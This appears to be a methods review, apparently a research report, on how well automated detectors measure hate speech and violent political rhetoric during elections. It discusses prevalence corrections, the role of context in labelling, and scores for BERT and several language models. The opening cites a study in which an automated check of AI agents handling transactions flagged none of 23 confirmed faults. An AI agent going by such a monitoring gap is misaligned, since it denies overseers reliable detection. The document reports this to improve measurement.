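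The estimator can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on automated checks of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the check flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 faults. With no flags, the formula returns zero or a negative number.

A small error in f can also change the corrected hate share a lot. If researchers test the detector on 1,000 harmless posts and it flags three, the 95% interval for f runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%. With a reported share of 1.10%, the corrected share could then range from about 0.3% to 1.3%.

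The Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes that the detector flags the same share of hateful posts in both periods, and the same share of harmless posts. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) compared this kind of assumption with the assumption that a given score means the same probability of toxicity in both periods. They had people label about 3,500 comments on news stories from August 2021, then used Perspective to estimate toxicity on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for every week of 2022. The two assumptions gave different estimates, and towards the end of the year they led to opposite conclusions about whether Twitter was more toxic than Reddit.

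Their data also contain a false decline. In May 2022, Perspective began to return much lower scores for many comments, and the uncorrected estimates suddenly dropped. Anyone comparing that spring with the campaign for the US midterms in November could have mistaken the software change for a fall in toxicity. Wu and Resnick largely removed the drop by rescoring their labelled comments with the new version and assuming stable probabilities.

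Errors can even reverse a finding. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) simulated a study in which a classifier made systematic mistakes, and the uncorrected estimate had the opposite sign to the true effect. Only two of the four corrections tested recovered the true effect.

### Violent rhetoric against US officials

Violent rhetoric against 26 prominent US officials rose by 241% between the year starting in October 2021 and the year starting in October 2024, according to *Tick tock traitor* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. The study covers threats, veiled threats, dehumanising language and wishes for death or harm, so it measures violent language rather than hate speech.

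The researchers chose 13 Republican and 13 Democratic officials who had already received credible threats. They searched X, Reddit, Bluesky, YouTube and thousands of forums for posts in which an official's name appeared near a violent word. They found about 16 million posts and analysed a random 5%, or 800,000, because limits on data access meant that downloading all of them would have taken more than 200 days.

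OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then removed posts unrelated to violent rhetoric from the sample, and GPT-4o judged the rest by stricter criteria, which left about 12,500. Many of these named one person and threatened another. For one public figure, 85% of the violent posts that mentioned their X account were aimed at somebody else. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o again to identify the person being threatened, which left about 8,500 posts aimed at the 26 officials. Multiplying by 20 gives their estimate of at least 170,000 such posts on these platforms.

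Donald Trump was the target of 47% of the violent posts. Those against Republicans rose by 364% and those against Democrats by 124%, and the gap opened after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump. The total grew during the 2024 election and the transition, and kept growing afterwards.

ISD also reports spikes for individuals, such as a 1,600% rise above the monthly median for Governor Gavin Newsom during the Los Angeles protests of June 2025. These spikes start from very low numbers. Excluding Trump, the sample has about 4,500 posts for 25 officials over 48 months, or fewer than four per official per month.

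To check the models, the researchers labelled 700 posts by hand and found an F1 score of 0.80, with two false positives and two false negatives. From these figures it is possible to work out how many violent posts the models got right. If TP is the number of correctly flagged posts,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + 2 + 2) = 0.80, so TP = 8

The models therefore flagged about ten of the 700 posts, eight of them correctly, and missed two they should have flagged. That rate is close to the 1.6% they flagged in the full sample. Precision and recall are both 80% (8 out of 10), but because the test is so small, the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. The false-positive rate is 0.3% (2 out of 690), with an interval from 0.04% to 1.0%. The full sample of 800,000 posts gives a precise flagging rate, but the evidence on how often the models were right comes from 12 posts.

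Another test of the same two models was too small to settle much. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and then GPT-4o to find hate speech among widely reposted Bluesky posts. On 133 hand-labelled posts, GPT-4o was 97.7% accurate, but its F1 score for hate was only 0.40. It caught one of three hateful posts and wrongly flagged one that mocked Islamophobic reasoning. If it had caught one more hateful post, its F1 score would have been 0.67.

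### How much of the 241% is left

ISD compared the violent posts with two other series. Posts about puppies, pizza and football grew by only 6%, so a general increase in collected posts doesn't explain the rise. Posts that mentioned the officials near violent words, before the models had sorted them, grew by 179%. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives the change in violent posts per mention:

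3.41 / 2.79 ≈ 1.22

Most of the 241% increase therefore came from the search matching more posts, while violent posts per matching mention rose by about 22%.

The rise in the count is well supported. Even if precision had fallen from 97% to 44% between the two years, the number of correctly flagged posts would still have grown by about 55%. The 22% rise per mention is much less certain. Given the flagged share in the whole sample, an increase in the false-positive rate from 0.3% to about 0.6% would produce nearly all of it. If recall had instead fallen from 80% to 60%, the true rise per mention would have been about 70%. One set of 700 posts for all four years can't show whether either change happened.

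The 179% is also an awkward measure of total discussion because the search required violent words. The figure would rise if people talked about the officials more, or if they used more violent language when they did. The number of all posts naming the officials would have been a better denominator.

### Why test scores look better than real performance

Ten violent posts in 700 is a lot compared with hate speech on an ordinary day. *HateDay* randomly sampled 20,000 tweets from September 2022 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, with three people labelling each tweet. On average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The Kenyan sample contained 31 hateful tweets, so even labelling 20,000 tweets gives only a rough estimate of how well a detector finds hate there.

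The researchers scored detectors by average precision, which averages precision over every possible threshold. Across models, languages and countries, it was 87.2% on test sentences written to probe known weaknesses, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Random scoring would get about 0.7% on those tweets, so the detectors did much better than chance but far worse than on the other tests. Even the best detector for each language or country never had both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold.

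Detectors score better on academic datasets partly because those datasets contain so much hate, which raises precision. The detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.3% would have a precision of 99.6% if half the posts were hateful, 73% if 1% were and about 44% if 0.3% were. In two thirds of the languages and countries, the academic datasets also contain less hate about politics than the random tweets.

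*HateDay* found detector errors that elections would make more common. Offensive but not hateful tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets, so more swearing in a campaign would add false alarms. Political hate was also over-represented among the hateful tweets that the detectors missed in 10 of the 12 samples. If a campaign shifts hate from other subjects to politics, recall could fall even without new vocabulary.

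*HateDay* counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, and they made up 66% of the hate in German. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) extended the labelling to 540,000 tweets and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. That figure is lower than *HateDay*'s, probably partly because the later study follows Twitter's own rules. They also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, which caught most of the hate only by flagging a great many harmless tweets. No threshold for the other detectors gave both high precision and high recall.

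Those detectors did rank hate well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. They are therefore much more useful for choosing which posts people should review than for counting hate on their own.

The amount of hate in a test set can also distort comparisons between years. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) ran 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o, one of ISD's two models, had an F1 score for hateful posts of 0.76 on the 2017 posts and 0.60 on the 2022 posts. The researchers interpret such drops as a sign that models fail to keep up with changing language.

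Most of the fall in GPT-4o's F1 score probably came from a smaller share of hateful posts in the test set. One model identified none of the hateful posts in any year, and its scores on harmless posts imply that this share dropped from about half to under a third. GPT-4o's scores imply a recall of about 81% in both years and a false-positive rate that rose from about 31% to 36%. Even if neither rate had changed, the smaller share of hateful posts would have lowered the F1 score to about 0.64.

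Language change did affect the models in another experiment. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word of the same meaning, and GPT-4o changed its label for 9% of the sentences. They list October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, so all the posts in ISD's final year are newer than that data.

### Hate that the search never found

The 90% recall that Siegel and colleagues reported covers only tweets that contained a listed word. Their detector's overall recall is a product:

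overall recall = share of hate that the list matches × classifier's recall on matched posts

If the list matches 60% of hateful tweets, overall recall is 54%. Suppose users then adopt new code words, and the list matches only 40%. Overall recall falls to 36%, so the detector would find a third less hate even though the true amount had not changed. The measured 90% recall would stay the same, because the test includes only tweets that match the list. ISD's check has the same limitation, since all 700 posts contained a violent word near an official's name, and its researchers acknowledge that they probably missed coded language.

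Researchers can measure the gap by sampling the posts that the search left out. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) did this with 5 million police reports on Texas car crashes. A word search picked out 6,840 reports that might mention a pregnant person, and a model confirmed 5,333. The model also read a random tenth of the reports the search had left out. Corrected for both kinds of error, the estimated total was 5,467, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577, so the search had missed very little. A word list for hate would probably miss far more, because people can express hate in many more ways than they can write that someone is pregnant.

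### Checks for a surge estimate

ISD's study has a large random sample, a comparison with unrelated topics and a published error count, which is more than many monitoring reports offer. A trustworthy estimate of a surge in hate share also needs checks that can catch a change in the detector's errors:

1. People label posts from both the baseline and the election period, without seeing the dates. About 150 flagged posts per period would usually be enough to catch the false surge in the heated-talk case, where precision falls from 73% to 57%. About 1,500 unflagged posts per period would usually reveal the drop in recall to 50%.
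2. The unflagged posts include some that the search terms didn't match. If hate is too rare for a random sample to find, researchers can pick more posts with high scores and weight the results to correct for it. At Pinterest this raised the share of rule-breaking items among those labelled by 6 to 11 times.
3. The same version of the detector, with the same settings, scores both periods, so researchers rescore the baseline instead of reusing old results.
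4. The report gives the total number of posts in each period, collected without hostile search words, as well as the number flagged.
5. The margin of error includes the uncertainty in precision and recall as well as the sampling of posts. Rafe and Das did this by redrawing their data at random many times and repeating the whole calculation.
6. A second detector of a different kind gives a similar change. Wu and Resnick suggest this as a test of whether a correction's assumptions are reasonable, though two detectors that both mistake insults for hate could agree on a surge that never happened.

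## How political context changes what a post means

People often need political context to understand an election post well enough to label it correctly. Political context means the facts outside the post that determine its meaning, such as whom it is about, who wrote it and what had just happened. For example, "Get rid of her" could be a call to vote a mayor out or to hurt her. Doctor and colleagues left such phrases out of their count of violent rhetoric against US officials because the writer might mean removing the official by election.

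Under another set of labelling instructions, a similar phrase gets the opposite label. Annotators for *Violent Political Rhetoric on Twitter*, which covers tweets from 2020, had to consider whether a violent phrase referred to something plainly non-violent, such as an election. A tweet looking forward to November, "when we kick your ass out of the White House", counts as a metaphor for electoral defeat, while "REMOVE EVERY DEMOCRAT!!!!" counts as an intention of physical harm. Two teams could therefore report different numbers of violent posts from the same collection, even if both followed their own rules correctly.

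### The target

The post "This has no place in our town hall" is criticism of Dana Brook under a story about her unpaid taxes, but an attack on her for her religion under a photograph of her at prayer. A post may also target someone other than the person its author is replying to.

Hua, Ristenpart and Naaman (2020), in *Towards Measuring Adversarial Twitter Interactions against Candidates in the US Midterm Elections*, collected 1.7 million tweets by, to or about 786 candidates for the House of Representatives in the seven weeks before the 2018 vote. They were looking for tweets meant to hurt, embarrass or humiliate a candidate, which is a wider category than hate speech. They flagged tweets that scored above 0.7 on Perspective and read samples of 100. In the sample of flagged replies, 97 were hostile, but only 75 were hostile to the candidate being replied to. In the sample of flagged tweets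 that mentioned a candidate, only 56 were hostile to that candidate.

Omar Navarro, a Republican running against the long-serving Democrat Maxine Waters, was an extreme case. Of 100 flagged replies to him, 91 were hostile and only 18 were aimed at him. Many Republicans were attacking Waters in their replies to him. Anyone who counted abuse by recipient could have reported a surge against Navarro in a week when Waters was in the news.

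To work out which candidate a hostile tweet was aimed at, Hua and colleagues inferred each user's party from profile hashtags, retweets and the accounts the user followed. They counted a hostile tweet as aimed at a candidate only if its author leaned towards the other party. This raised the share of correctly attributed replies from 75% to 93% and cut the number of hostile tweets counted per candidate by 36% on average. But the method depends on the US two-party system. It would fail in a primary, where the rivals belong to the same party, and be hard to apply in a country with many parties.

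### The speaker

People who use a slur, quote it or condemn it all type the same word. Siegel and colleagues had annotators label 5,400 tweets and check whether the ones without hate speech were condemning it. They dropped this question for the other 20,000 tweets to keep the task short and cheap. Under the instructions for *Violent Political Rhetoric on Twitter*, a quoted threat normally doesn't count as violent rhetoric, because annotators can't tell from the quotation alone what the person quoting it wants. It may count if that person introduces it with "I love it".

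Detectors can mistake condemnation for hate. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a paper on posts that combine text and images, includes a post that called a meme "violence wrapped in hate speech", with a hashtag supporting trans rights. One detector labelled the post homophobic.

The meaning of a post also depends on whether the speaker can act on it. According to the labelling guide for *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), one post could have counted as violence if President Trump had written it, because he had the power to do what it described. Candidates in a campaign are asking voters for that kind of power. If a candidate who would control the police writes "We will deal with these people," it may be a plan, whereas the same post from an anonymous account is bluster.

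### The conversation

A reply can read very differently once the reader sees what it answers. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news comment that accused somebody of "innate bigotry and racism". Of the raters who saw it alone, 70% called it toxic, but none did after reading the comment it answered, which accused immigrants of ruining their own country's environment and coming to do the same again.

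Context can also make a harmless-looking reply hateful. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) gives the example of "A brick is more effective", which looks neutral on its own but replies to a comment that proposed hitting a woman in the face with a chair.

Election arguments contain a lot of sarcasm, which often makes sense only to someone who knows what the author is mocking. During the pandemic, one user told a Republican senator and Trump's eldest son to "just shoot all the sick people". The labelling instructions for *Violent Political Rhetoric on Twitter* treat this as irony, because the user opposed letting sick people die. Keyword searches make the problem worse, because they may collect a reply that names a candidate but miss the comment it answers if that comment doesn't name one.

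### The event of the day

In August 2016, a reader commented "Merkel would never say NO" on a Fox News story headlined "German lawmakers approve 'no means no' rape law after Cologne assaults". The headline makes the comment a sexual insult. Without it, the comment looks like a remark about the German chancellor's negotiating style. Gao and Huang (2017) used this example in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* to argue that detectors need the article as well as the comment.

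Campaigns produce many references to current events, and some become unintelligible within months. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, Doctor and colleagues found calls for someone "with better aim". A reader who had never heard of the shooting might think the phrase was about sport.

Sometimes the context needed to interpret a post emerges only later. In 2018, Cesar Sayoc tweeted "Nice home in Cambridge see you soon" to Senator Elizabeth Warren. A month later he mailed 16 bombs to prominent critics of Trump, though none to Warren. Hua and colleagues conclude that the tweet was probably a threat, but nobody reading it that day could have known this from its words.

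### Local history and nicknames

Hua and colleagues also searched for words that were hostile only when aimed at a particular candidate. For each candidate, they built a network that linked users to the accounts they followed and the words they used, and linked words to others with similar meanings. A program then followed links at random many times, starting from users who supported the opposing party and had sent a toxic tweet to one of the candidate's fellow party members. It frequently reached words that hostile users and their contacts favoured, and those words got high scores.

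The table shows four of the results. The last column covers tweets containing the word that supporters of the other party sent to the candidate.

| Candidate | Word | What it referred to | Flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammar Campa-Najjar | "terrorist" | His grandfather, whom assassins killed because he was suspected of planning the 1972 Munich massacre | 35% |
| Duncan Hunter | "wife" | He had blamed his wife for the embezzlement he was charged with | 34% |
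| Ilhan Omar | "brother" | A false story that she had married her brother to get him US residency | 21% |
| Lena Epstein | "rabbi" | After the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting, she invited a rabbi who believes in Jesus to a rally | 18% |

The researchers read ten tweets for each of the 50 highest-scoring pairs of candidate and word. In 21 pairs, the word exposed hostility that general-purpose software would probably miss, such as "Fartenberry" for Congressman Jeff Fortenberry. Another 14 pairs contained openly hostile words like "racist", and the other 15 contained words like "vote" that had no single hostile use. Because the researchers examined only the top of the list, the results don't show how much of this hostility detectors miss.

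Much of what the method found isn't hate speech. Mocking Hunter over his wife doesn't attack a group. Calling Campa-Najjar a terrorist because of his grandfather comes closer, since the United Nations definition includes attacks based on descent. Software would need data on the family's history to tell the two apart, and the relevant background differs in every election.

### Coded language

Coded language gives ordinary-looking words a hateful or threatening meaning that a community shares. Around the 2016 US election, far-right users replaced ethnic slurs with company names, such as "skypes" for Jews and "yahoos" for Latinos. A word list that includes these names also flags ordinary complaints about video calls. Siegel and colleagues leaned towards counting such substitutes as hate speech, since it is hard to see why a call to "kill all the skypes" should not count if everyone knows who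 is meant.

The rest of a sentence often shows that a word is code. In *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017) looked for words that play the same grammatical role as a given word, first in ordinary text and then in text full of hate speech. The closest matches for "skypes" included WhatsApp and Snapchat in ordinary text, but "cockroaches" and a slur for Black people in the hate speech text. Readers can often tell that "skypes" refers to people when a post talks about deporting them or expelling them from a homeland, since neither can happen to a company.

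The researchers also tested whether annotators could spot hateful use without knowing the code. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, annotators scored 0.87 for posts from extremist communities and 0.68 for posts found by keyword. They largely agreed with each other, but their labels could still be wrong.

Other codes depend on an image or on knowing a subculture. Christopher reports that a Facebook post from the day after the 2026 midterms showed a sniper on a rooftop with the caption "Vote from the rooftops". The slogan means that if voting fails, it is time to take up arms. Without the picture, the caption could pass for an appeal to vote. Barry Popik's *Vote from the rooftops*, an entry on the phrase's history, includes a 2002 message about gun-show merchandise that paired the slogan with a sniper, so its appearance after a Democratic victory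 isn't evidence of a new code.

Christopher also describes a post predicting that Abdul El-Sayed "won't be around too long". Before the vote, that might have meant he would lose. But he had just won a Senate seat, so it looks more like a veiled threat, though the writer could have been predicting a scandal.

Some hateful metaphors contain no recognisably hateful term. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* includes a post about "weeds in the white roses", which annotators labelled racist but a detector treated as a remark about flowers. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) builds a collection of posts like this. Each had to look to outsiders like policy concern, cultural commentary or a factual claim, while people familiar with exclusionary communities would recognise the framing. Such posts blend in easily during elections, because ordinary campaigning also uses words like "remove", "fight" and "take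 back".

### Testing whether context changes labels

These examples support a common argument about why detectors do badly on election speech:

1. What a post means often depends on facts outside its text.
2. The detector doesn't have those facts.
3. If it had them, it would label the post correctly.

If all three premises hold, missing context explains the errors. The examples prove that meaning can depend on context, but researchers picked them because they were striking. Four experiments measured how often it happens by having people label posts with and without the preceding conversation:

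| Study | Posts | What the second group of labels took into account | Labels that changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2020 | 250 Wikipedia discussion comments | Previous comment and thread title | 5.2% | More toxic: 4.4% to 6.4% |
| Menini and colleagues, 2021 | 8,018 tweets | All earlier tweets in the thread | At least 8% | Less abusive: 18% to 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues, 2021 | 10,000 news comments | Previous comment | 5.3% | Mostly less toxic |
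| Yu and colleagues, 2022 | 6,846 Reddit replies | Previous comment | About 38%, calculated from the paper's figures | Slightly more hate, much more opposition to hate |

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, compared how two groups of annotators labelled 250 comments, one group with context and one without. Context changed 13 labels, nine towards toxic and four away from it. This small number is weak evidence that detectors can ignore the conversation, because both groups called nearly all the comments non-toxic. Annotators called 11 comments toxic without context and 16 with it, and only seven were on both lists. Of the 20 comments that either group called toxic, 13 depended on the context.

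The sample is too small to show which way context tends to shift labels. Even if context had no overall tendency, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about a quarter of the time. In a larger test, the share of comments labelled toxic rose from 0.6% to 1.5%, but the two groups labelled different comments.

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) found that the number of Twitter posts labelled abusive fell from 1,472 to 800 once annotators could read the thread. Swearing explains much of the difference. The correlation between profanity and the abusive label fell from 0.77 to 0.39, because the threads often showed friends joking. The same pool of workers produced both sets of labels, about three months apart, so a change of annotators is an unlikely cause.

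The researchers also found that annotators rated tweets in longer threads as less abusive. When annotators saw the context, they labeled 12% of tweets with one earlier tweet as abusive, compared with 6% of those with more than five. But they also labeled fewer of the long-thread tweets as abusive when they read them alone, 14% compared with 20%. The sample may also exaggerate how often context excuses a tweet. When the researchers went back to Twitter, only 38% of the abusive tweets were still online, compared with 55% of the others, and the worst may have disappeared first.

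Xenos and colleagues found that 94.7% of comments kept the same yes-or-no toxicity label when raters saw the previous comment. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. The labels without context came from an earlier project with different raters, which may explain some of the drop.

Yu and colleagues found far more changes, partly because they selected conversations that contained hate words and used three labels: hate, neutral and "counter-hate" (opposition to hate). Among replies that annotators labelled counter-hate after reading the previous comment, annotators who saw only the reply had called 55.1% neutral and 18.7% hateful. (The paper's text describes these shifts in reverse, but its table and examples fit this reading.) Different people made the two sets of labels, so they would have disagreed on some comments even with the same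 information.

Most posts therefore keep their label, but context matters much more for posts that look hostile or contain hate words, which are the ones that word lists and keyword searches find. Its effect also depends on the setting. On Twitter, swearing often turns out to be harmless in context, while on Wikipedia a polite-looking reply can turn out to be a jibe.

The effect of context may also depend on which group a post is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025) used a language model to write conversations around posts about eight groups. The conversations made posts about Muslims, women and Black people look more toxic and posts about the other groups look less toxic. The posts were also machine-generated, so the study doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms.

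Labelling without context can create a false surge. Suppose a collection contains original posts that mention a candidate and replies, and 10% of each are abusive. Annotators who can't see the threads judge the original posts correctly but label 18% of the replies abusive, as in the Twitter experiment. If replies grow from half of the collection to three quarters as the vote nears, the measured share of abuse rises from 14% to 16%, even though the actual share is still 10%.

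All four experiments gave annotators only the conversation as context, not a candidate's family history or the day's news, so the evidence that those other kinds of context change labels is still mainly cases like those Hua and colleagues found.

### Would context fix the errors?

The second premise is true of a word list and of Perspective, which scores only the text it receives. It is less true of large language models, whose training data may have covered the Munich massacre or the 2016 company-name slurs. But they don't have access to what a candidate said yesterday unless someone supplies it. No detector could have had the deciding fact in Sayoc's case.

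Gao and Huang made an early attempt to give hate speech classifiers context. They labelled all 1,528 comments from ten popular Fox News discussions in August 2016 and found 435 hateful. They then trained two kinds of classifier with and without the article's headline and the commenter's screen name. Adding both raised the F1 score of a classifier based on word and letter patterns from 0.52 to 0.54. For a neural network, adding the headline raised the score from 0.50 to 0.55, but adding only the screen name slightly lowered it.

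These gains are small, and the study's design may have inflated them. There were only ten headlines, so each one identified a discussion. If the researchers split the comments at random for testing, the classifier could have learned which discussions attracted the most hate without learning how a headline changes a comment's meaning. The screen names may also have worked as a shortcut, since a name like "nocommie11" reveals some of the user's views.

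Later attempts to give detectors context had mixed results. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that simply attaching the earlier messages to a post lowered performance in the study by Menini and colleagues. Current language models can also respond to context differently from people. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured how much more likely a reply was to be rated toxic if it answered a toxic comment. Based on human ratings, the ratio was 2.48 when raters saw only the reply and 3.36 when they saw both comments. For all seven language models tested, the ratio instead fell when the models were given both comments.

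Some errors come from a post's wording rather than from missing facts. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrongly flagged as toxic 12% of harmless news comments that contained no "you" or similar word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed its answer when the researchers replaced "you" with "they". Replies to candidates are full of "you", so this bias could easily inflate counts of election abuse.

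## How well detectors do on election posts

In tests on election and political posts, detectors mostly reach F1 scores between 0.5 and 0.8 for hateful, offensive or uncivil content. Large language models avoid some of the worst failures of older software, but they can flag a lot of ordinary political criticism. Most of the tests count insults to politicians as well as hate speech, so the scores show how well detectors recognise hostile political talk in general.

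### Classifiers trained on labelled posts

In tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, a classifier recognised support for a candidate far more reliably than hate. Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, collected 382,210 tweets from the six weeks before the vote to a week after it. They had 3,000 of them labelled for stance towards the candidates and for whether they were hateful or offensive. The hateful or offensive category covered 352 tweets (11.7%) and mixes hate speech with abuse, because nicknames such as "Dementia Joe" counted as offensive.

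The researchers trained BERT on 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score was 0.89 for detecting support for Donald Trump, 0.91 for support for Joe Biden and 0.53 for hateful or offensive tweets. The classifier flagged "He's a badass!!!", which a Trump supporter meant as praise, and missed a tweet that likened the Democrats to the Nazis.

Those scores may overstate how much harder hate is to detect. The collection had 1,236 tweets in favour of Biden to learn from, but only 352 hateful ones. For opposition to Biden, with 404 tweets, the F1 score was 0.64, much closer to the score for hate. Supporters also often add hashtags such as #Trump2020, which reveal their stance.

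The same model did much worse on the election tweets when Grimminger and Klinger trained it on other researchers' data. After training on a widely used set of 24,783 English tweets, it scored 0.98 on held-back tweets from that set but 0.14 on the election tweets. It flagged 93% of the harmless election tweets, probably because most of its training tweets were hateful or offensive. When trained on a collection of Twitter and Facebook posts instead, it scored 0.29 on the election tweets.

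Some researchers save work by labelling accounts instead of posts. For *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter*, Jaki and De Smedt (2018) picked 112 far-right profiles by hand around the German federal election of September 2017 and collected over 50,000 of their tweets as examples of hate. They compared these with 50,000 "safe" tweets, about 20,000 by elected politicians and 30,000 by other people writing about subjects such as family, work and holidays. A detector trained on the two sets could separate many of the tweets by subject alone. If tweets by one account appeared in both the training and the test data, it could also learn to recognise the author.

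Many of the far-right tweets simply pass on news of a crime by a foreigner. Jaki and De Smedt do not consider citing a crime report hate speech, but the profiles did so on average once every three hours, and only about people of foreign origin. The hostility lies in that pattern, which a detector misses if it classifies one tweet at a time. Such a detector may learn that crime reports are hateful and flag a newspaper's tweet about the same case.

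### Hindi tweets from India's state elections

Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but far fewer labelled datasets than English. In *Uncovering Political Hate Speech During Indian Election Campaign*, Jafri, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) released IEHate, a set of 11,457 Hindi tweets from the campaign for the early 2022 state elections. They tested methods from simple classifiers to BERT-like models, and human evaluators outscored the algorithms.

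A year later, *CHUNAV* (Jafri, Rauniyar and colleagues, 2024) described a collection of the same size from the same months. It apparently contains the same tweets, with added labels for the target of each hateful one. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian-language resources, lists *CHUNAV* as an election-specific collection of Hindi hate speech.

Annotators labelled 970 of the tweets (8.5%) as hateful. Only 154 of these targeted a community, such as a caste or religious group, while 400 targeted individuals and 415 targeted organisations such as parties. One tweet labelled hateful blames the Congress party for leaving Goa in "slavery" for 15 years after Indian independence. Under the United Nations' or Meta's definition, this is criticism of a party's record rather than hate speech. A detector trained on these labels would learn to flag such criticism, and doing so would raise its F1 score.

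The collection is also easier to classify than the posts found in real monitoring. The researchers removed tweets whose label the annotators couldn't settle. They also left out tweets that might depend on local circumstances because these were hard to classify, though political context matters most for them.

Some of the labels used to score detectors are wrong. *NLPineers@ NLU of Devanagari Script Languages 2025* (2024), an entry in a competition to detect hate speech in Hindi and Nepali, gives examples from the competition's data. One tweet labelled hateful only reports a claim by Rahul Gandhi, a Congress leader, that his party would form the next government. A detector that classified this tweet as harmless would be marked wrong.

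### Language models on US debates

Presidential debates allow a direct comparison between trained classifiers and LLMs, although they are formal speech, not online posts. In *Analysing Personal Attacks in U.S. Presidential Debates*, Goyal, Chandra and Singh (2025) labelled 2,239 sentences from six debates in 2016, 2020 and 2024. They marked 350 as personal attacks, which included mockery, insults and accusations of misconduct.

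The first detector tested was HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained on abusive Reddit comments. It was given no debate examples and flagged 2,076 of the 2,239 sentences. Its F1 score was 0.27, about the same as a program would get by flagging every sentence.

They then trained ordinary BERT on 80% of the sentences and tested it on 224 others, 35 of which were attacks. Five LLMs labelled the same 224 sentences from written instructions, without any training on debates:

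| Model | Attacks found, of 35 | False alarms, of 189 | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on debates | 26 | 16 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 13 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Grok 3 | 32 | 18 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 11 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 13 | 0.80 |

The paper gives BERT an F1 score of 0.89, but that averages over attacks and harmless sentences, and most sentences are harmless. The table uses BERT's F1 score for attacks alone, calculated from its error counts, which is comparable with the LLMs' scores. By that measure, four of the five LLMs did better than BERT, which was trained on about 1,800 local examples. The test included only 35 attacks, so the differences among those four could easily be chance.

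### Language models on Korean political comments

LLMs did much worse on Korean news comments. Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *From Ground Trust to Truth*, collected 9.28 million comments on political news stories from 2024, a year that ended with President Yoon Suk-yeol's declaration of martial law. They labelled the comments as offensive or not in three ways:

- Five classifiers, each trained on a different older collection of Korean posts, took a vote. The newest of those posts dated from March 2022.
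- Three small Korean LLMs voted on each comment, using five versions of the prompt.
- One of the LLMs argued both sides of the question and then acted as judge.

The classifiers labelled 62% of comments offensive, while the LLM vote and the debate method each labelled 83%. Nobody had labelled the 9.28 million comments by hand, so the researchers combined the three results by majority vote and used that as the answer key. The LLM vote scored 0.92 against this key, but the key was partly made of the LLMs' own answers, so the score measures agreement among methods more than accuracy.

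Yu and colleagues also had five university graduates label 120 comments. The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to work out the errors on that sample:

| Method | Offensive comments found, of 42 | Harmless comments flagged, of 78 | F1 for offensive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on older posts | 41 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Vote by three LLMs | 42 | 54 | 0.61 |
| LLM debate | 42 | 58 | 0.59 |

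The paper's scores of 0.66, 0.54 and 0.50 are averages over both classes. Human annotators labeled 35% of the sample offensive, while the LLM vote labeled 80% offensive. Across the whole collection, the LLM vote labeled 83% offensive. Correcting for its error rates on the sample with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers that to about 46%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

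Many of the false alarms were probably political criticism. One comment asked where fairness and common sense had gone if the government was rejecting an investigation into Kim Keon-hee, the president's wife, that 70% of the public wanted. Both LLM methods labelled it offensive, but the older classifiers didn't. The debate method and the older classifiers also flagged a comment warning that politicians who listen only to hardcore supporters are bound to fail.

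Differing definitions may explain part of this. The annotators' instructions exempted criticism that expressed an opinion without targeting anyone, but some of the LLM prompts used a definition that covered "combative language" about parties or ideologies, which includes a lot of normal argument. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 7.8 billion parameters, so the largest models may not make the same errors.

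### Tests of 2026 models

A test from May 2026 used much stronger models and found moderate scores on hostile political talk. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, ran nine models on 34 labelling tasks from political science, usually with 500 texts each. Five models ran on a laptop and four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were commercial services. Five of the tasks are close to abuse, though none measures hate speech alone:

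| Texts | Label | Best model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by members of the US Congress | Uncivil | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 |
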